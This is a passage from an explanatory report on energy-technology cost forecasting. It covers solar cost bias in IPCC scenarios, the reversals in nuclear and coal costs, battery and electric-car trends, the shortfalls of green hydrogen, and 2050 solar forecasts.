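Way and colleagues found that earlier energy-economy models greatly overestimated future solar costs. Baumgärtner and Farmer looked for the same bias in about 570 newer scenarios from 13 models, taken from the database for the IPCC's 2022 report. For each scenario, they used its solar capacity for 2040 to forecast the cost of building solar, then compared that forecast with the cost in the scenario.

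Solar costs were above Baumgärtner and Farmer's median forecast in 85% of the scenarios. Wind costs were above the median forecast in 38%, so there was no similar bias. The scenarios also covered too narrow a range. None had solar costs in the lowest 15% of the outcomes that Baumgärtner and Farmer consider possible, and some assumed less solar capacity in 2040 than the world already has.

Most of the solar bias comes from old data. Modellers built many of the scenarios before 2020, so even their 2020 costs are projections, and nearly all are too high. When Baumgärtner and Farmer rescaled each scenario to start from the actual 2020 cost, the share above their own median fell from 85% to 25%. Most of the models are then slightly more optimistic about solar costs than Baumgärtner and Farmer are.

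In the newer scenarios, the assumed rate of improvement in solar power looks reasonable, and updating the starting price removes most of the error. This weakens a common argument for optimism, which critics could make against the older models, that modellers do not understand how fast solar power improves. Policymakers who use the newer scenarios without updating the starting price will still overestimate the cost of solar power.

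### China's share of the decline

Baumgärtner and Farmer argue that China, which many people credit with making solar power cheap, accounts for only about 0.05% of the decline in solar costs. They estimate that solar electricity became 1,000 times cheaper between 1957 and 2005, before Chinese panels reached the world market, and has become another ten times cheaper since, a 10,000-fold fall in total. They attribute about half of the later fall to China, because Chinese panels cost about a sixth as much as panels in Japan's protected market. They treat this half as a factor of 5 and divide it by 10,000 to get 0.05%.

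That figure is roughly right if you count dollars saved per unit of electricity. Suppose the cost fell from $10,000 to $10 and then to $1. The second step saves $9 of the $9,999 total, and half of that $9 is about 0.05% of the total. But by this measure, the fall in cost since 2005 accounts for only 0.1% of the decline, even though solar power became cheap enough to compete with coal and gas in those years.

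Percentage declines are better measured in logarithms, which count every halving of the cost equally. This is also how Baumgärtner and Farmer measure costs in the rest of their paper. A fall by a factor of 5 is then about 17% of a fall by a factor of 10,000:

log 5 ÷ log 10,000 = 0.70 ÷ 4 = 0.17

On the same scale, China accounts for 70% of the decline since 2006. If "half" of the later fall means half on the logarithmic scale, the factor is about 3.2 rather than 5, and China's share of the whole decline is 12.5%.

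All these figures depend on the comparison with Japan, which is a weak guide to what would have happened without China. Japanese panels were expensive partly because of trade protection, and companies in other countries might have built large factories if Chinese ones had not. Most of the decline still came before China entered the market. But China's contribution came when solar power was close to competing with fossil fuels, and it was hundreds of times larger than 0.05% suggests.

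## Nuclear and coal power, where costs stopped falling

People expect solar power to keep getting cheaper mainly because it has done so for decades. Nuclear and coal power once got steadily cheaper too. Until the late 1960s, the cost of reactors fell by about a quarter with each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity. The cost of coal-fired electricity in the United States fell by 90% between 1902 and 1970. Both trends then reversed. Farmer and Lafond left nuclear electricity out of their backtests, so their error estimates do not account for a reversal like nuclear power's.

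### Forecasts of nuclear capacity

In the 1950s Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, spoke of a day when nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter". According to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*, he meant that customers would pay a low flat fee however much they used.

In 1962, the official forecast for US nuclear capacity in 1980 was 40 GW. Orders then surged, and in the first nine and a half months of 1967 alone, utilities planned 30 new nuclear plants, according to an account from the time in Resources. The forecast for 1980 rose to 145 GW that year and 151 GW in 1971, then fell to 102 GW in 1974, according to a table from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Actual capacity in 1980 was about 55 GW, so the 1962 forecast was too low and the later ones were all too high, by a factor of up to 2.7. Forecasters probably relied too much on orders,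 many of which utilities later cancelled.

Longer-range forecasts were less accurate. The US Department of Energy expected the country to have 1,200 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000, but it had 98 GW, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Around 1980, the IAEA projected 1,030 to 1,650 GW worldwide in 2000. Even in 2015, the world had only 383 GW.

France shows that such a forecast can fail even when a government carries out its plans. French planners expected 158 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000, according to Global Chance, a French group of energy experts. France built 66 GW, which still supplied almost 80% of its electricity. Much of the shortfall arose because demand grew more slowly than planned. The planners had expected electricity use to double every ten years and reach 750 TWh in 2000, but it reached only about 430 TWh.

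### The reversal in nuclear costs

The largest collection of nuclear construction costs covers 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all power reactors built. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published it in 2016, comparing reactors by overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises their results.

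Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, used these data to calculate learning rates before and after costs started to rise. A negative rate means costs rose by that percentage with each doubling of the world's cumulative nuclear capacity.

| Country | Early learning rate | Later learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23% | −94% |
| France | 34% | −28% |
| West Germany | 28% | −82% |
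| Japan | 35% | −56% |
| Canada | 27% | −23% |
| India | 7% | −54% |
| South Korea | no early reactors | 33% |
| All seven | 24% | −23% |

If the early trend for all seven countries had continued, reactors would have cost about $430 per kW in 2015, in 2010 dollars. Lang estimates that they cost around ten times as much. The early learning rate for reactors was 24%, nearly the same as the 23% that Lafond and colleagues found for solar panels. A high learning rate therefore does not guarantee that costs will keep falling.

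The reversal was most extreme in the United States. Plants started in the late 1960s cost 1,000 dollars per kW or less, and those started ten years later cost nine times as much, according to *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), a review by the American think tank IFP. At 75 plants examined in 1982, the final cost was two to four times the first estimate. Regulators had issued 21 guides to acceptable design and construction by 1971 and 143 by 1978, and they often changed the rules during construction, so workers had to tear out finished work. One analysis of plants built between 1976 and 1988 traced 72% of the cost increase to indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, and at least 30% to regulation. The shares overlap because new rules create work for engineers and supervisors.

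Nuclear power's troubles began before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, though many people blame the accident and it did add to costs. Utilities had already made 40% of their reactor cancellations by then, as Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) point out in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*.

### How much French costs rose

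France avoided most of the American problems. A single state-owned utility, EDF, ordered 58 reactors in a few standard designs, under stable regulation. Grubler (2010) argued in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* that costs rose even so, and called this "negative learning by doing". If he is right, the cause may lie in the technology itself.

The costs of individual reactors were not public at the time, so Grubler inferred them. A longer version, *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009), explains the method. Grubler took EDF's total construction spending for each year and divided it among the reactors under construction, assuming that spending on each rose to a peak midway and then fell. The cost per kW rose from about 4,200 francs for reactors started in 1974 to 14,500 francs for the last four, in 1998 money. Allowing for uncertainty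 in the data, Grubler concluded that costs had risen about 3.5-fold. Average construction time doubled, from 63 to 126 months.

In 2012 France's national audit office published actual costs for pairs of reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, found that Grubler's estimates had been about right for the early reactors but much too high for the late ones. In the audit data, costs rose by a factor of only about 1.5 between the first unit and the last.

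Koomey and colleagues, including Grubler, reply that the auditors left out 10 billion euros of engineering, labour and start-up costs, and that the total should be 83 billion, not 73 billion. But if those costs were spread evenly, every reactor would cost about 14% more and the increase would still be 1.5-fold. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque put the last reactor at 1,250 euros per kW, and at that rate the last four cost about 7 billion euros together. For the increase to be 3.5-fold, nearly all of the missing 10 billion would have to belong to those four.

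Interest accounts for some of the gap, because Grubler's figures include it and the audit figures do not. If spending is spread evenly over construction and the interest rate is 8%, interest adds about 23% to the cost of a reactor that takes 63 months to build and about 54% to one that takes 126 months. That would turn a 1.5-fold increase into a 1.9-fold one. An increase of 1.5-fold to 2-fold therefore looks more likely than 3.5-fold, but costs rose in both sets of data as France gained experience.

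Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also found that costs fell with experience among reactors of the same type but rose when EDF moved to a larger or newer design. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because they had only 29 pairs of reactors, and size, experience and construction time all increased together. An ordinary regression could not separate their effects, and they got a clear result only after combining these variables statistically. Still, the finding fits the history as told by Grubler, who blames the increase mainly on larger reactors and on the decision to replace a proven American design with a French one, and thinks safety improvements played a small part.

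### Which reactors to count

After studying seven countries, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Their best example is South Korea, which began by importing large, proven reactors instead of developing its own. One utility designed, built and operated all the reactors, and costs fell continuously.

Koomey and colleagues object that the Korean figures come from that utility and have had no independent audit. They also object to leaving out interest, which matters more for reactors than for most power plants because reactors take so long to build. In the six countries other than Korea, costs mostly rose from the 1970s onwards.

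The sharpest disagreement is over whether to count the early American reactors. The demonstration plants of the 1950s and early 1960s had capacities of tens of megawatts, or a couple of hundred at most. They were followed by plants of 600 to 800 MW, which manufacturers sold at fixed prices between 1964 and 1967. Costs fell within both groups, so including them gives American nuclear power a period of rapid learning before costs rose, while excluding them leaves only the rise. Koomey and colleagues want to exclude them because such plants reveal little about the cost of a 1,000 MW reactor.

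They are right if the aim is to estimate what a modern reactor costs. But a test of extrapolation as a method has to include the early reactors, because they were the only record a forecaster had in 1968. That forecaster would have seen a learning rate above 20% and could not have told from the cost data alone that it was about to turn negative. There was a warning in the engineering, though, since utilities were ordering reactors much larger than any that had been built.

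Koomey and colleagues also criticise combining countries in one curve, and Lang's results support them. The pooled later rate of −23% is as mild as Canada's, the mildest among the six countries where costs rose. This is partly because much of the later construction took place in South Korea and India, where reactors cost less. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus themselves say that nuclear power has no single learning rate. Even for South Korea alone, the rate is 33% when experience is measured by global capacity and 12% when it is measured by Korean capacity.

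### Chinese reactors

China is now the most important test of whether large reactors must become more expensive. It had 58 reactors operating in 2024 and has approved about ten more each year since 2022. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, found that China's construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. Chinese builders usually finish a reactor in five or six years, about half the time French and American builders take.

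The researchers attribute the decline mainly to replacing imports. Some Chinese-made components, such as tubes and pumps, cost half as much as imported ones. Stable regulation and standard designs also helped. State-owned companies could borrow cheaply, though overnight costs exclude interest.

These results contradict the idea that nuclear costs must always rise, but they do not show a learning curve like that of solar panels. A country can switch from imported to domestic parts only once. Since making that switch, China has built dozens more reactors at roughly constant cost, which implies a learning rate near zero. In 2025 Wang Binghua, a former head of a major Chinese nuclear company, called the construction cost of the newest generation of reactors "a very serious and urgent issue", according to GMT8 Press' *State Nuclear Power Corporation's former chairman Wang Binghua* (2025).

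The contrast with France is also greater than the published chart suggested. The chart showed France's newest reactor, Flamanville 3, at 4 dollars per watt, the lowest available estimate. In a correction, Liu and colleagues report that French auditors now put the cost at more than 10 dollars per watt.

### Coal plants and the price of coal

Nuclear electricity became expensive because the plants did. Coal power also has a cost that better plants cannot remove. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, reconstructed the American cost from 1882 to 2006 from its parts:

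cost = running cost + (coal price + transport) ÷ (energy content of coal × plant efficiency) + (building cost × capital recovery factor) ÷ yearly output per kW

Here the running cost excludes fuel, and efficiency is the share of the coal's energy that the plant turns into electricity. The researchers then calculated how much each factor contributed to the change in the total. A minus sign in the table means the factor's effect was opposite to the overall change.

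| Factor | Share of the fall, 1902–1970 | Share of the rise, 1970–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Plant efficiency | 55% | 1% |
| Hours of use | 26% | −5% |
| Building cost | 12% | 88% |
| Running cost | 11% | 10% |
| Transport of coal | 3% | −16% |
| Interest rate | −1% | 13% |
| Price of coal | −2% | −5% |
| Energy content of coal | −4% | 14% |

In 2006 money, the cost of coal-fired electricity fell from about 30 cents per kWh in 1902 to 3 cents in 1970, then rose to nearly 5 cents by 2006. A forecaster in 1970 who extended the average annual percentage decline of the previous 68 years would have predicted 0.9 cents for 2006, less than a fifth of the actual cost.

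A forecaster in 1970 who looked at each source of progress separately might have foreseen that coal power costs would stop falling. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of coal's energy into electricity. The average reached about 33% in the early 1960s and then stopped rising, so efficiency gains, which had produced more than half of the progress, had ended several years before 1970. The next largest source, running plants for more hours, is also limited, because a year has only 8,760 hours. Solar panels are less exposed to this problem. Their efficiency also has physical limits, but Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik attribute less than a quarter of the past fall in panel costs to efficiency gains.

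The price of coal has gone up and down for 130 years with no clear trend. McNerney and colleagues tested whether it follows a random walk and could not rule this out. They attribute this to coal being a traded commodity. If everyone knew that the price would rise quickly, traders would buy coal now and store it, which would push up the price at once. Nobody can make a similar profit by storing solar panels that will be cheaper next year.

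Coal prices therefore set what the researchers call a "fluctuating floor" under the cost of coal-fired electricity. In 2006, fuel and plant construction each made up a little under half of that cost, so even if the plants had been free, the electricity would have cost more than half as much. A large improvement in efficiency, from 33% to 43%, would cut the fuel cost by only 23%. Wind power's floor comes instead from the cost of building the wind farm.

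The cost of building a coal plant had fallen by a factor of more than five by 1970 but doubled by 1987, partly because new laws required plants to emit less pollution. Equipment to remove sulphur added about 15% to the cost of a plant and in effect made it a different product. McNerney and colleagues argue that cost trends are likely to break when a product has to meet new standards. Reactors also became a different product when regulators required protection against earthquakes, fires and broken pipes.

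### What might make solar different

Koomey and colleagues distinguish saving money by making each unit larger, as reactor builders hoped to do, from saving money by producing more units, as solar panel makers do. But larger reactors were more complex and took longer to build. The world has built about 600 reactors, if 349 are 58% of the total. The solar capacity added in 2025 alone amounts to about a billion panels, at roughly 600 watts each. Panel manufacturers can test a change within months, but reactor builders may wait a decade to find out whether a change worked.

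Standard designs, factory production and stable rules could all make such repetition more useful. These features usually occur together, so we cannot tell from two or three technologies how much each one matters. In France, costs rose despite stable rules. Factory production also does not fully explain how fast costs fall. Wind turbines are made in factories, but their cost has fallen by only about 4% a year. The balance-of-system cost of solar farms, which includes a lot of work on site, has fallen about as fast as the cost of panels.

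Differences between a success and a failure are easy to find afterwards, so it matters whether anyone pointed to these before the outcome was known. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, critics of nuclear power argued that its growing complexity would keep raising costs, though costs had already been rising for a decade. Researchers had published the distinction between large units and mass production by 2007, before most of the recent fall in solar costs and before the overruns at Flamanville.

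In a 2009 report, Grubler advised analysts to assume that new reactors would cost about 5,000 dollars per kW, close to the cost of solar power at the time, and warned that even this might be too low. Flamanville has since cost about twice that, while solar farms now cost less than 1,000 dollars per kW on average. But Grubler listed very large solar plants in deserts among the projects likely to overrun their budgets. If that meant plants made of ordinary panels, the prediction was wrong, because large solar farms have become much cheaper. Evidently, a large project can benefit from mass production if it consists of many small, identical parts.

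### Small reactors

Many companies and governments hope to give nuclear power the same advantage with small modular reactors, which factories would produce in large numbers. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of nuclear experts, reports that the US Department of Energy has shifted its support towards these reactors. The panel also reports that the two newest large US reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost about $16.5 billion per GW, double the estimate on which regulators based their approval.

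Making reactors smaller could also raise their cost per kW at first. A 1981 study cited by Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that doubling a reactor's size reduced its cost per kW by 13%. At that rate, a 300 MW reactor would start out 32% more expensive per kW than one of 1,200 MW. To make up the difference, manufacturers would need to increase their cumulative production about sixfold with a learning rate of 10%, or more than fortyfold with a learning rate of 5%. Later American studies found that larger reactors cost more per kW, in which case small ones would not have this initial disadvantage.

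New designs have other early costs. According to the MIT Climate Portal, the MIT nuclear engineer Jacopo Buongiorno blames some of Vogtle's problems on using a design new to the United States and on starting construction before the detailed plans were finished. Small reactors will also need foundations, safety reviews and licences, which factories cannot supply. In France, experience seems to have lowered costs only among reactors of the same type. If buyers divide their orders among a dozen small designs, each manufacturer may build too few reactors for experience to lower its costs much.

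## Batteries and hydrogen electrolysers since 2020

Factories can mass-produce both batteries and electrolysers from small, identical parts, so their manufacturers should benefit from the repetition that reactor builders lack. In their 2022 forecast, Way and colleagues used learning curves to project the costs of both. Battery prices have since fallen roughly as expected, with two interruptions. Electrolysers made outside China have become more expensive, and developers have opened only a small part of the capacity they announced.

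### How fast batteries have improved

Early estimates of the learning rate for lithium-ion batteries ranged from 14% to 30%. After five doublings of production, a battery would cost 47% of its original price at the lower rate and 17% at the higher one. The price data behind these studies also varied widely, and simple extrapolations reached $75 per kWh at dates from 2009 to 2027.

Ziegler and Trancik (2020), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, tried to explain the differences. They collected 25 series of prices or costs, traced them to their original sources where possible and adjusted them for inflation. Some of the disagreement arose because earlier researchers had mixed different products, such as battery cells of different shapes, or cells and packs. A pack contains many cells plus a casing and electronics, so cells and packs have different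 prices.

The price of lithium-ion cells fell by about 97% after they went on sale in 1991, and by an average of 13% a year between 1992 and 2016. The learning rate depends on which cells one counts and what use one assumes for the battery.

| What the buyer pays for | Learning rate, all cells | Learning rate, cylindrical cells |
|---|---|---|
| Energy stored | 20% | 24% |
| Energy stored, with credit for compactness | 27% | 31% |

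The second row is higher because cells also came to hold more energy for their size. If a manufacturer halves the volume of a 1 kWh battery and charges the same for it, the price per kWh stays the same. A phone or car maker still gains a lot from the smaller battery, though someone storing solar power in a field gains much less. Ziegler and Trancik suggested that batteries for stationary storage might fall in price faster, since their designers can ignore size and weight.

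In 2025 stationary storage became the cheapest type of battery pack for the first time, at 70 dollars per kWh, according to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025). One reason was lithium iron phosphate (LFP), a battery chemistry that stores less energy per kilogram than the nickel-based alternative but averaged 81 dollars per kWh in 2025, compared with 128 for nickel-based packs. Because of the shift to LFP, the recent fall in price per kWh somewhat overstates progress, since part of it comes from buyers accepting a bulkier battery. Before 2016, price per kWh understated progress because cells were getting denser.

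### Forecast and actual battery prices

BloombergNEF surveys battery pack prices every year and usually publishes a forecast with the results. The table compares some of its forecasts with the prices in later surveys, in dollars per kWh. The forecasts made in 2021 come from Energy-Storage.news' *BloombergNEF* (2021), and the forecast for 2026 comes from EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025). The prices for 2023 to 2025 come from Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025).

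| Year | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 135 (made in 2021) | above 139 |
| 2023 | | 139 |
| 2024 | under 100 (made in 2021) | 115 |
| 2025 | | 108 |
| 2026 | 105 (made in 2025) | 117 |

In 2021 BloombergNEF warned that battery prices might rise the next year. They did, for the first time since the survey began in 2010, because raw materials had become more expensive. The forecast for 2024 looks about 15% too low, but it was almost exactly right if it was in 2021 dollars. US consumer prices rose by about 16% between 2021 and 2024, so the 2024 price of 115 dollars was equivalent to about 99 dollars in 2021.

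The forecast for 2026 was a fall in pack prices, but they rose by 5% to $117 per kWh, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). BloombergNEF calculates that increase from $111, the 2025 price in 2026 money. The forecast, also in 2026 money, was about $108, which was 8% too low.

Stationary storage accounted for most of the unexpected rise in battery pack prices. Its pack prices rose 23% to $89 per kWh, while those for electric cars rose only 2% to $104 per kWh. Chinese developers wanted more storage than the industry had expected, and LFP cells ran short as material prices rose.

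Governments added to the price increase. China cut its tax rebate on exported batteries from 9% to 6% in April and introduced a 2% consumption tax in September, as Lu (2026) reports in *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？*. China will end the rebate in January 2027 and double the tax later that year. Tariffs and the cost of local production raised North American prices by 16%, to 145 dollars, while European prices fell by 4%, to 130 dollars.

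The 2026 increase also started from an unusually low 2025 price, which BloombergNEF attributed partly to Chinese factories making more cells than they could sell and to "cut-throat competition". Stationary pack prices fell by 45% in 2025, so even after the 2026 increase they were about 30% lower than in 2024.

Pack prices are 92% below their 2010 level after inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). That is an average fall of about 15% a year. Way and colleagues estimated yearly shocks of 10% for grid batteries. If pack prices have shocks of that size, they should rise in about one year in 17, even with such a steep downward trend. They have risen twice in 16 years, which is slightly more often than expected but not enough to show that the trend has broken.

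BloombergNEF expects prices to fall again in 2027. Evelina Stoikou, who leads its battery research, says in Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that policies and shortages can move prices in the near term but typically don't change their path over five or ten years. She also expects gentler declines than in the past. The price of lithium carbonate, a key material, has dropped from about 210,000 to 80,000 yuan a tonne, which gives the forecast some support. An executive at the Chinese company Envision told Lu that this drop alone could make storage systems at least 15% cheaper, though Envision sells such systems and intends to keep part of the saving as profit.

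### Electric-car sales

Electric car sales have grown as batteries have become cheaper. World sales, including plug-in hybrids, rose from about 3 million in 2020 to 21 million in 2025, and BloombergNEF estimates 23 million for 2026, according to figures that the Energy Transitions Commission reproduces. The table compares these sales, in millions of cars, with two simple forecasts that anyone could have made a year ahead. One assumes that sales grow by the same number of cars as in the previous year, and the other assumes that they grow by the same percentage.

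| Year | Same increase | Same growth rate | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 12 | 10 |
| 2023 | 14 | 17 | 14 |
| 2024 | 18 | 20 | 18 |
| 2025 | 22 | 23 | 21 |
| 2026 | 24 | 25 | 23 (estimate) |

Exponential extrapolation would have overestimated electric car sales every year. Straight-line extrapolation came closer each time, though it was slightly too high in the last two years. Since 2021, sales have grown by 2 to 4 million cars a year, so the growth rate has dropped from 67% in 2022 to about 10% in 2026. BloombergNEF's forecast is also close to a straight line, with sales rising by about 3 million cars a year to 35 million in 2030, but sales grew by less than that in 2026.

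The electric car market still has room to grow, even though its growth rate has slowed. More than half of new cars in China are electric, but only about 11% in North America. The price of batteries helps to explain the gap. According to BloombergNEF, electric cars in China already cost no more than petrol cars in almost every size class, while in Europe and North America they were still more expensive. Battery packs cost 56% more in Europe and 44% more in North America than in China in 2025, and tariffs have since widened the American price gap to 65%. Replacing the cars already on the road, about 90% of which still have only a combustion engine, will take much longer than winning new sales.

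### Announced hydrogen projects

Industry uses more than 100 million tonnes of hydrogen a year, mainly to refine oil and make fertiliser and other chemicals. Nearly all of it comes from fossil fuels. Green hydrogen, which electrolysers make from water using renewable electricity, could replace this supply. It could also be used in steelmaking, shipping and aviation, where it is difficult to use batteries or direct electric power.

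In the early 2020s, developers announced hundreds of green hydrogen projects. *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (Odenweller and Ueckerdt, 2024) compares successive yearly versions of a global project database to track what happened to 137 projects that developers had planned to open in 2022.

| Outcome (share of announced capacity) | Projects listed in 2021 | Projects listed in 2022 |
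|---|---|---|
| Opened on time | 2% | 4% |
| Delayed | 42% | 71% |
| Disappeared from the database | 56% | 25% |

The second column is more damning. Of the capacity that developers were still promising for 2022 in that year's list, 96% did not arrive. In 2021 they had planned to add 3.19 GW in 2022, but the world added 0.15 GW.

Projects that were further along were more likely to open on time. No project still awaiting a final investment decision, the point at which owners commit the money, opened on time. Among projects listed in 2021 that had passed this point or were already under construction, only 15% opened on time.

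The pandemic and Europe's energy crisis disrupted construction in 2022, so it may have been an unusually bad year, but 2023 was little better. By October 2023, Odenweller and Ueckerdt had found that at most 14% of the green hydrogen capacity planned for that year would open on time. Zaremba (2026) reports in *Only 7% of Global Green Hydrogen Capacity Was Finished on Schedule* that the final share was 7%.

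Total capacity is a more lenient test than whether plants open on time, since a plant that starts a year late still makes hydrogen. Developers had expected global electrolyser capacity to reach 3.8 GW in 2022 and 9.4 GW in 2023. It was just over 4 GW at the end of 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2026* (2026). Capacity therefore reached the 2022 figure about three years late, and was still less than half the 2023 figure two years after it was due.

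Meanwhile, the electrolyser capacity announced for 2030 almost tripled between 2021 and 2023, from 153 to 441 GW. That was enough to satisfy 10 of the 15 scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C that Odenweller and Ueckerdt examined, but 97% of the announced capacity had no final investment decision.

The plans have since shrunk. The IEA tracks announced production of low-emissions hydrogen, which includes hydrogen from fossil fuels with carbon capture. Its total for 2030 fell from 49 million tonnes in 2024 to 37 million in 2025, according to DevelopmentAid's *Clean hydrogen growth slows but expansion continues*, and then to 27 million in 2026. The IEA thinks only a little over 6 million tonnes are committed or have a strong chance of operating by 2030, down from 10 million a year earlier. Hydrogen Fuel News' *Hydrogen's Reality Check* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 the Netherlands lowered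 its expectations for electrolysers in 2030 and a large steelmaker gave back German government support.

### Why electrolysers did not get cheaper

Way and colleagues' 2022 forecast started from an electrolyser cost of 1,313 dollars per kW in 2020, or about 1,500 in 2023 dollars. Odenweller and Ueckerdt, using an IEA estimate, put the 2023 cost at 1,850 dollars. For 2025, according to the trade news service Argus, the IEA estimates 1,900 to 2,500 dollars for systems made outside China. These estimates may not all include the same parts of an installation, so the real increase could be smaller than it appears, but they show no sign of a fall. Capacity roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, which should have cut costs by 16% at the forecast's learning rate of 8.6%.

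Inflation and higher interest rates explain part of the increase. Learning did not offset it because the part that factories can mass-produce, the stack where electricity splits the water, makes up only about 25% of the cost. The rest is pumps, power equipment, engineering and construction, much of which builders adapt to each site. As with wind farms, the parts that don't improve limit the total saving. If only the stack got cheaper, by 20% with every doubling of production, the whole system would cost just 17% less after five doublings. In an electric car's battery pack, by contrast, the cells account for 75% of the price, and factories make the rest too.

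Installing a Chinese electrolyser in China cost only 500 to 1,100 dollars per kW in 2025, so the technology is not inherently expensive. But much of the cost advantage disappears when the same machine is installed abroad, in Europe for example, because engineering, construction and allowances for overruns make up so much of the total cost there.

The electrolyser is also only part of the cost of hydrogen. Making a kilogram takes roughly 52 kWh of electricity, which costs 2.34 dollars at 45 dollars per MWh, close to the average cost of new solar power in 2025. If an electrolyser costs 1,850 dollars per kW, runs for 4,000 hours a year and must earn back 10% of its cost each year, it adds 2.41 dollars. The stack accounts for about 60 cents of the 4.75 dollar total, or 13%, so the hydrogen would still cost more than 4 dollars per kilogram if the stack were free.

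A kilogram of hydrogen contains about 33 kWh of energy, so hydrogen at 4.75 dollars per kilogram costs about 140 dollars per MWh. Natural gas at 10 dollars per million British thermal units, a high price in the United States, costs 34 dollars per MWh. Burning a MWh of gas emits about 0.2 tonnes of CO2, so closing the gap at those prices would take a carbon price of around 500 dollars per tonne.

### Who buys the first expensive units

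Batteries were once far too expensive for ordinary cars. The 92% fall in pack prices since 2010 implies that packs then cost about 1,460 dollars per kWh in today's money. At that price, a phone battery, which holds about a hundredth of a kWh, would cost 15 dollars, and a 60 kWh car battery 88,000 dollars. Phone buyers could easily pay 15 dollars, and they had no fuel-powered alternative. Their purchases gave manufacturers years of experience before the car market opened.

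Green hydrogen has had no such customers. It is chemically the same as hydrogen from natural gas, so a refinery or fertiliser plant gains nothing from it except lower emissions. It therefore has to compete on price from the start or depend on government subsidies or mandates. Odenweller and Ueckerdt estimate that without carbon prices, completing all the projects announced for 2030 would take about $1.6 trillion in subsidies, far more than governments have offered.

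New uses of hydrogen face further obstacles. An electric car can charge from the existing grid, but a steelmaker switching to hydrogen needs a different kind of furnace, a supplier, and usually a pipeline or storage. Each investor has reason to wait for the others. A company that rebuilds a steelworks for hydrogen can't easily change it back if the fuel turns out to be scarce or expensive.

California's hydrogen car market has begun to lose its early customers. After two decades of effort, the state had 57 hydrogen filling stations in 2026, down from 65 in 2023, and only about two thirds of them worked. Hydrogen cost four times as much per mile as petrol. Zaremba reports that the number of registered hydrogen cars fell for the first time in 2025, to about 14,000.

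Costs fall along a learning curve only if someone buys the early, expensive units, so building factories is not enough. Manufacturers can make 58 GW of electrolysers a year, according to Argus, but the world installed only about 2 GW in 2025. Battery makers also built too many factories, but when they cut their prices, demand for storage grew so much that some cells were in short supply by 2026.

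For the same reason, lists of announced projects are weak evidence of deployment. Announcing a plant is easy and can help a developer win a subsidy or reserve a site, whereas a customer who signs a binding contract takes a real risk. In 2025 buyers agreed to take about 1.7 million tonnes of low-emissions hydrogen a year, but the IEA found that only around 20% of this was under firm contracts. Among projects in the news in late November 2026, those that moved ahead tended to have an existing user such as a refinery, steelworks or bus depot, according to Hydrogen Fuel News' *Hydrogen's Execution Gap* (2026).

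Optimists can point out that hydrogen is still growing quickly. Electrolyser capacity doubled in both 2024 and 2025, faster than the 60% annual growth in the Fast Transition scenario. Spending on low-emissions hydrogen projects nearly doubled in 2025, to almost 7 billion dollars, and *Hydrogen investment projected to hit a bureaucratic cap on growth* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that it will reach a new high in 2026. According to Argus (2026), the IEA considers cancellations and bankruptcies typical of a young industry and thinks the hydrogen "bubble" is far from bursting. REGlobal's *energy technology perspectives 2026 iea report* (2026) notes that the IEA also compares the growth it expects by 2030 to the early expansion of solar power.

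The comparison is fair for growth rates, but electrolysers are starting from almost nothing. If capacity doubled every year from 4 GW in 2025, it would reach 128 GW in 2030, less than a third of what developers had announced by 2023. At 60% annual growth, it would reach about 42 GW. Growth may also be slowing in China, which installed nearly three quarters of the new capacity in 2025 but approved fewer new projects than the year before. The IEA expects new Chinese support schemes to revive investment. Elsewhere, according to the IEA, projects that could produce 22 million tonnes of hydrogen a year will probably not start production by 2030 unless their owners commit the money by early 2027.

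## Two 2026 forecasts of solar power in 2050

Neither electrolyser capacity nor solar capacity can double every year for long, so a forecast for 2050 depends mainly on when growth slows and the capacity at which it stops. In 2026, two research groups published forecasts of solar power in 2050. Both gave uncertainty ranges and tested their methods on past data, but their central estimates differ by a factor of about eight.

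*Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth based on historical national experience* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that solar panels will supply 21% of the world's electricity in 2050. Wagenvoort's Oxford thesis, which puts the median date for net-zero emissions at 2068, forecasts that solar panels will deliver about as much useful energy in 2050 as the world now gets from all sources.

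### Why early data cannot show where growth will stop

The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve:

output in year t = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the saturation level, k is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the year of fastest growth, when output reaches half of L. While output is tiny compared with L, it grows almost exponentially at the rate k. L barely affects the curve at that stage, so it is very hard to estimate from early data.

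The table compares two curves that both start at 0.1 with a k of 0.3, or growth of about 35% a year.

| Years from start | Curve that levels off at 10 | Curve that levels off at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
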